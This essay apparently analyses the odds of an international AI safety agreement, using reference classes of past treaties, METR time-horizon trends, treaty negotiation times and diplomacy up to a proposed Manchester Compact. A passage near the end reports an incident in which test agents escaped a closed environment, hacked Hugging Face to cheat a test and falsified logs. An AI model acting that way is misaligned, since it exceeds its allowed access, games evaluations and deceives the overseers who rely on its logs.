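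The paper's "Tragedy Index", which scores how hard it is to coordinate on a problem, has a similar weakness. AI scores about 3,981, or about 1,000 if leaders discount the risk of catastrophe. Dasdan calls the lower score comparable to climate change and bank runs. He claims in the abstract that AI is "orders-of-magnitude" worse than these, but by the higher score it would be only about four times worse. The comparison with bank runs also weakens the case for pessimism, because governments have prevented most of them by insuring deposits.

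Dasdan makes predictions that events could refute. Dasdan expects voluntary pauses to fail or collapse quickly, and accepts that a verified pause of at least 12 months by the major developers would count against the theory. None of the pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 comes close to meeting that standard.

### Choosing a reference class

People often estimate the chance that something new will succeed from how often similar things have succeeded. Those similar cases are called the reference class. This method is difficult to apply to an AI treaty because the treaty belongs to many reference classes at once.

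One class is treaties outside trade and finance that have many members. Hoffman and colleagues don't report what share of these treaties worked, so we will suppose that one in ten did.

Another is attempts by great powers to limit their own weapons. A possible list since 1920 has 13:

- the naval conferences of 1922, 1927 and 1930
- the world disarmament conference of 1932–34
- the atomic plans of 1946
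- the partial and complete bans on nuclear tests
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the missile limits of 1972 and 1979
- the nuclear treaties of 1987, 1991 and 2010

Seven produced limits that took effect and that members broadly kept. The others ended without an agreement, never came into force or, for germ weapons, failed to stop a huge secret programme.

A third class contains attempts to control a technology that armies and businesses both wanted badly. Two attempts on the list arguably qualify, and both failed. At the disarmament conference, France proposed international control of civil aircraft so that nobody could turn them into bombers. The other attempt, in 1946, was to control atomic energy, which many people expected to transform industry.

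Two failures don't prove that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple correction for small numbers, estimates the chance of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the first attempt. The figures below are illustrative.

| Reference class | Successes | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties with many members, outside trade and finance | 1 in 10, assumed | 10% |
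| Great powers limiting their own weapons | 7 of 13 | 53% |
| The same, counting only deep agreements | 3 of 13 | 27% |
| Technology vital to armies and businesses | 0 of 2 | 25% |

The count of deep agreements excludes the partial test ban, because testing continued underground, and the missile limits of 1972, because they required little of either side. It also excludes the treaties of 1987 and 1991, because the Cold War was ending anyway. Excluding these agreements halves the estimate, even though the historical facts are the same.

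The estimates range from 10 to 53 per cent because people who choose different classes of treaty make different assumptions about what determines success. Someone who starts from treaties with many members assumes that the number of members matters. Someone who starts from arms agreements gives more weight to the fact that powerful rivals are limiting themselves, and someone who starts from aircraft and atomic energy gives the most weight to AI's commercial value. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore both cite history correctly and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of five.

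Limiting the class to cases more like AI leaves fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise. With no successes in two attempts, the same method puts the success rate between zero and 63 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Using several classes is better than searching for the right one. Giving equal weight to the 10, 53 and 25 per cent estimates produces 29 per cent. Giving 60 per cent of the weight to treaties with many members, and 20 per cent to each of the others, produces 22 per cent. Giving the 60 per cent to arms agreements instead produces 39 per cent. These results still differ, but by much less than the estimates from single classes.

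They should also choose the classes and define success before looking up how often the cases succeeded. Otherwise they can too easily pick the class that gives the answer they already believe. If they then adjust for AI's special features, they should not count any feature twice. For example, the 25 per cent estimate already reflects AI's commercial value, so they should not lower it again for that reason.

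Most of these figures describe attempts that had already reached serious negotiations. The United States and China have not started negotiating limits on AI, so the chance of a treaty today is lower than it would be once they do. If there were a 40 per cent chance of serious talks, the 29 per cent estimate would fall to about 12 per cent.

A low success rate doesn't make a problem intractable, because tractability depends on how much the odds would improve with extra effort. In 1989 the Montreal Protocol had no fund for poorer countries, and India was still outside it. Based on earlier environmental treaties, it would have been reasonable to forecast that a treaty offering no payments was unlikely to reach universal membership.

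## Whether agreement can form faster than AI advances

Members of the Montreal Protocol had years to strengthen it because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. Governments may have much less time with AI. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to it when Britain hosts the group's leaders. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates that summit to 27–28 November 2027, which gives diplomats just under a year.

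### How far AI could advance in a year

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long human experts need for each task, let the model try the tasks, and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve puts its chance of success at

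1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half.

In a November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons would grow nearly tenfold (3.3 doublings) in the 362 days between Burnham's proposal and the Manchester summit.

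Other estimates give slower growth. Those in the lower three rows of the table come from figures that METR (2026) published in January.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth by the summit | Horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10 times | 7 working weeks |
| Models since 2023, newer tasks | 4.3 months | 7 times | 5 working weeks |
| Models since 2023, older tasks | 5.4 months | 5 times | 3 working weeks |
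| All models, newer tasks | 6.5 months | 4 times | 2½ working weeks |

The second and third rows cover roughly the same models, but the estimated doubling time fell by a fifth when METR changed the set of tasks. Even with the older tasks alone, the range of uncertainty was 129 to 211 days.

Critics doubt that we can infer much about real work from the measure. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that every task can be scored automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. The human completion times also came from a small, unrepresentative group. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with records of research tasks inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from general ability scores gave horizons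 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's other finding casts more doubt on the extrapolation. Between June and October, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap was widening. If that continues, AI will be much less than ten times better at messy research by the time leaders meet in Manchester.

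The extrapolation could also be too low, because AI now helps to build its successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR investigated this at Anthropic and found abilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own research work probably explained most of the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending may explain much of it. The cause matters for a treaty because spending has to level off at some point, while a feedback loop could keep shortening the doubling time.

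The trend is similar for cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the growth by November 2027 will be threefold or twentyfold, but almost no growth would be surprising.

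### How long treaties take

The next table shows how long seven agreements took to go from the first formal talks to legal force. The last column shows how many times AI's horizon would double in that period if it doubled every 3.6 months.

| Agreement | First talks | Talks to signing | Signing to force | Total | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 1 |
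| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | 3 months | 18 months | 21 months | 6 |
| New START | May 2009 | 11 months | 10 months | 21 months | 6 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 9 months | 16 months | 25 months | 7 |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | October 1958 | 57 months | 2 months | 59 months | 16 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | 52 months | 7 months | 59 months | 16 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | 79 months | 20 months | 99 months | 28 |

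Twenty-eight doublings would multiply the horizon by more than 200 million, which is too large a factor to take literally. The starting dates are also debatable. Governments had already signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and counting from then would add 21 months to the time the Montreal Protocol took.

To test whether any of these would be quick enough, suppose AI becomes too dangerous to leave without international rules once its horizon has grown a hundredfold, from 27 hours to about 16 months of work. This threshold is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, governments would have two years to reach an agreement. If it doubles every 6.5 months, they would have about three and a half. A treaty that took as long as New START would be ready in time at either rate, while one that took as long as the test ban would be too late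 at both. One that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would be a month late at the faster rate and a year and a half early at the slower one.

Governments can shorten the wait between signing an agreement and bringing it into force. The 1963 hotline agreement took effect the day it was signed. An American president can also make some agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. But a successor can drop them more easily, as happened with the Iran deal.

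Governments can also slow the technology while they negotiate. When talks on a test ban began in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or any inspectors. The halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. For most of the 57 months of talks, the delay therefore did much less harm than the table suggests. A similar freeze on large training runs would give AI negotiators time, but explosions are far easier to detect from abroad than training runs, and Trump has ruled out slowing down.

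### What governments have agreed since 2023

Governments began meeting about frontier AI fairly early. At a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's capabilities and risks. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the focus on safety.

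The focus then shifted away from safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show than a forum for managing AI. That June, G7 leaders issued a statement about AI and prosperity. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point out that the British and American testing institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names.

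Leicht wrote his pessimistic essay in the middle of this retreat, and the events of the following year support part of it. In three years many governments moved from safety to growth and partly back, the kind of instability he expected to wreck long negotiations. But in moving back they showed renewed interest in rules, which a pessimist writing in early 2025 had little reason to expect so soon.

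Burnham hopes to get his compact at the G20, whose members find it easy to agree in general terms. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that an arms race is not inevitable. This evidence is weak because the same governments were restricting each other's chips while they signed the documents, and the G20's 2019 AI principles were not binding. The United States then stayed away from the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

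In September 2026 all G20 members, including China and Russia, did agree on something more specific, but it was close to the opposite of what Burnham wants. They backed the "Carolina Principles", an American text. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that they are non-binding and discourage governments from creating new bodies to regulate AI. Leaders are due to adopt them in Florida this December, when Britain takes over the presidency. A compact could still rely on existing bodies such as AISI, but Britain will be asking governments for more scrutiny of AI within months of their promise to regulate it lightly.

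Later that month a different group of leaders asked for much more. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union endorsed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want:

- companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them
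- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes set levels of ability

The call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. Its signatories did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times notes in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). In *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Chatham House calls it "just a call to action" but thinks it may show that middle powers are learning to work together.

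Britain was absent even though Burnham wants to lead on the subject. The Armenian site Mitk cites a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said the government feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. The same article reports that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American testers had cleared them. Britain can't easily defy the American president because its influence over AI depends on testing American models.

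On the day of the leaders' call, the UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief, which was about AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 experts that February over American objections. The panel can influence what governments believe, but it has no power to inspect laboratories. The UN also has little money for anything larger. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, says that when governments discussed new institutions in 2024, there was no appetite for anything ambitious "and even less money".

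### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

The U.S. and China, the two countries that matter most, have mainly dealt with each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the White House's account of the September summit left unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune compares the channel with the U.S.-Soviet hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

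The channel will also need domestic institutions in both countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold, and probably employ technical staff. These steps require fairly few resources and wouldn't slow either country down, so they are a useful test of whether the two governments are serious. If Washington and Beijing can't agree within a year on which incidents to report, they are very unlikely to agree on prohibitions.

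Their November understanding that people should stay involved in major military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding covers more decisions, but it is harder to hold either side to it.

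Trump's public position has left little room for a treaty. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). In November he told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But he also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching.

China sounds more willing. Xi said in September that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, and China signed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris. But The Tribune judges that Beijing is taking the high ground in its rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability". Chinese state media have also accused the United States of using safety rules to control the technology. China risks little by supporting international rules while Trump is certain to reject them, so only an American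 offer would show how sincere that support is.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposal is the most developed plan for an agreement that includes both powers. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
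- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it

Developers could satisfy all four guardrails without accepting any limit on their models' capabilities. Burnham has not said what would happen to a country or company that ignored them, so the compact would lack the penalties that a strong institution needs. But the third guardrail would be valuable if it gave outsiders a right to enter laboratories, which they currently lack in the United States and China.

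Britain at least has some staff to offer, and Burnham is opening AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the Florida summit. The latest British Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, though the government hasn't said how much is for testing. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

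The compact's form is still undecided. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what it will look like and that Burnham will probably make no substantial move in Florida and start private talks instead. One senior figure described the plan as something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could set standards for its own markets, but neither of the leading AI powers would have to join.

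Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to draw up principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). It is a good precedent for speed. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and by the following April the G20 had created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators, without needing a treaty. However, the board grew out of an existing forum, every member had just lost a great deal of money, and no country thought the crisis could give it an advantage over the others.

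The table compares the main agreements and proposals.

| | Binding? | Who is missing | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley declaration, 2023** | No | Most countries | National testing institutes |
| **Paris statement, 2025** | No | United States, Britain | None for enforcement |
| **UN scientific panel, 2026** | No, it gives advice | The United States opposed it | 40 experts, no inspectors |
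| **Carolina Principles, 2026** | No | No G20 member | No new regulators |
| **Leaders' call, 2026** | No | United States, China, Britain, France and others | None |
| **US–China incident channel, 2026** | A political promise | All other countries | Would need technical staff in both |
| **Military understanding, 2026** | No, and unwritten | All other countries | None |
| **Manchester Compact, proposed** | Undecided | Nobody has signed yet | AISI |

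### How deep public concern goes

Sceptics say that public concern about AI is widespread but shallow. Polls so far support this view, since far more people favour a pause than name AI among their main concerns.

Even shallow concern can matter in a close election. Suppose 70 per cent of voters favour strict limits and 30 per cent oppose them. If 2 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second change parties over the issue, the party that favours limits gains a net 1.1 per cent of all voters. That widens its margin by 2.2 points, which would decide a few seats.

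The US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, roughly fit this picture. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news site Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that wanted safety rules did well, and those funded by the AI industry did poorly. These results may lead politicians to see opposing AI companies as politically safe, even if it wins them few votes.

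This makes an American law more likely than an international agreement. Congress can write rules for American companies, and can override a president's veto with two-thirds of both houses, but it can't negotiate with China. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Even if Congress voted for either, Trump would still decide whether to seek the same from Xi.

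Concern can also grow quickly. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how much more prominent the issue had become since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He spoke days after a cyberattack, apparently aided by AI, forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He also conceded that the world couldn't wait for his summit before acting.

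### What crises produce

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. But a crisis can make governments want an institution without helping them agree on one. The atomic agency opened 12 years after the bomb, and a more ambitious plan from 1946 failed while memories of it were fresh.

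The Chernobyl disaster shows that a crisis can speed up some agreements but not others. The Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, and neighbouring countries learned of it from radiation detectors in Sweden. In July, experts started drafting a convention that obliges members to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Governments signed it in September, and it took force in October. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before. But the convention left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, and a separate convention on reactor safety did not take force until 1996.

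Governments could easily follow the same pattern after an AI disaster. They might agree within months to report incidents, with exceptions for the armed forces, but only agree on rules for building the systems a decade later. If AI keeps advancing at its present speed, those rules could come far too late.

When the great powers all want something, they can move faster still. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council passed a binding resolution that required all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. It needed no ratification. The United States and China could use the same procedure for AI at any time, so the months and years in the treaty table mostly measure how long governments took to want the same thing. In its haste, however, the Council did not define terrorism, and some governments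 used that gap to justify laws against their domestic opponents.

Inspection takes longer because somebody has to hire and train the inspectors, but that work can start early. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons began inspecting sites within a few months of its treaty taking force in April 1997, because a preparatory commission had spent four years getting ready. An AI inspectorate could prepare in the same way before anyone had agreed on what it would enforce.

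The nearest thing to an AI crisis so far is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that agents OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. VOA, citing Reuters, says there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

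The political response was bipartisan. A Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" into their models. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend, Hawley proposed that companies pay for damage their systems cause. The incident convinced many of the senators that OpenAI had been careless, but it convinced far fewer that the United States should restrain itself. They split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

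Abroad, the signatories of the leaders' call pointed to such incidents, and Triolo expects that an AI agent breaking into foreign systems would be a likely reason to use the US–China hotline. Within about ten weeks, an incident that did very little damage had contributed to the call and may have helped to produce the hotline. That is quicker than pessimists might have expected, but no government accepted a binding limit.

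### The odds of a binding agreement

Few forecasts of a binding agreement include a date. ControlAI estimates a 10 per cent chance of a ban on superintelligence if it receives the funding it is seeking. The 2029 agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A* is part of a scenario, not a prediction.

Past treaties give a rough estimate of the chance of meeting the Manchester deadline. Of the eight nuclear agreements between 1953 and 2010 whose negotiating times appear earlier, governments concluded two, the hotline agreement and New START, within a year of starting talks. By Laplace's rule, two successes in eight give a 30 per cent chance that new talks would finish within a year. This estimate is generous because the list leaves out failed talks, the hotline agreement didn't limit weapons, and New START's negotiators could reuse an earlier treaty. It also assumes that serious talks have begun. If there is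 a one in ten chance that the United States and China start negotiating limits on AI early in 2027, the chance that they finish by the Manchester summit is about 3 per cent.

That figure is low almost entirely because of the one-in-ten chance that both governments will negotiate. If they were already willing, the same calculation would give 30 per cent. Their present unwillingness lowers the odds as much as a tenfold increase in the speed of AI progress would.
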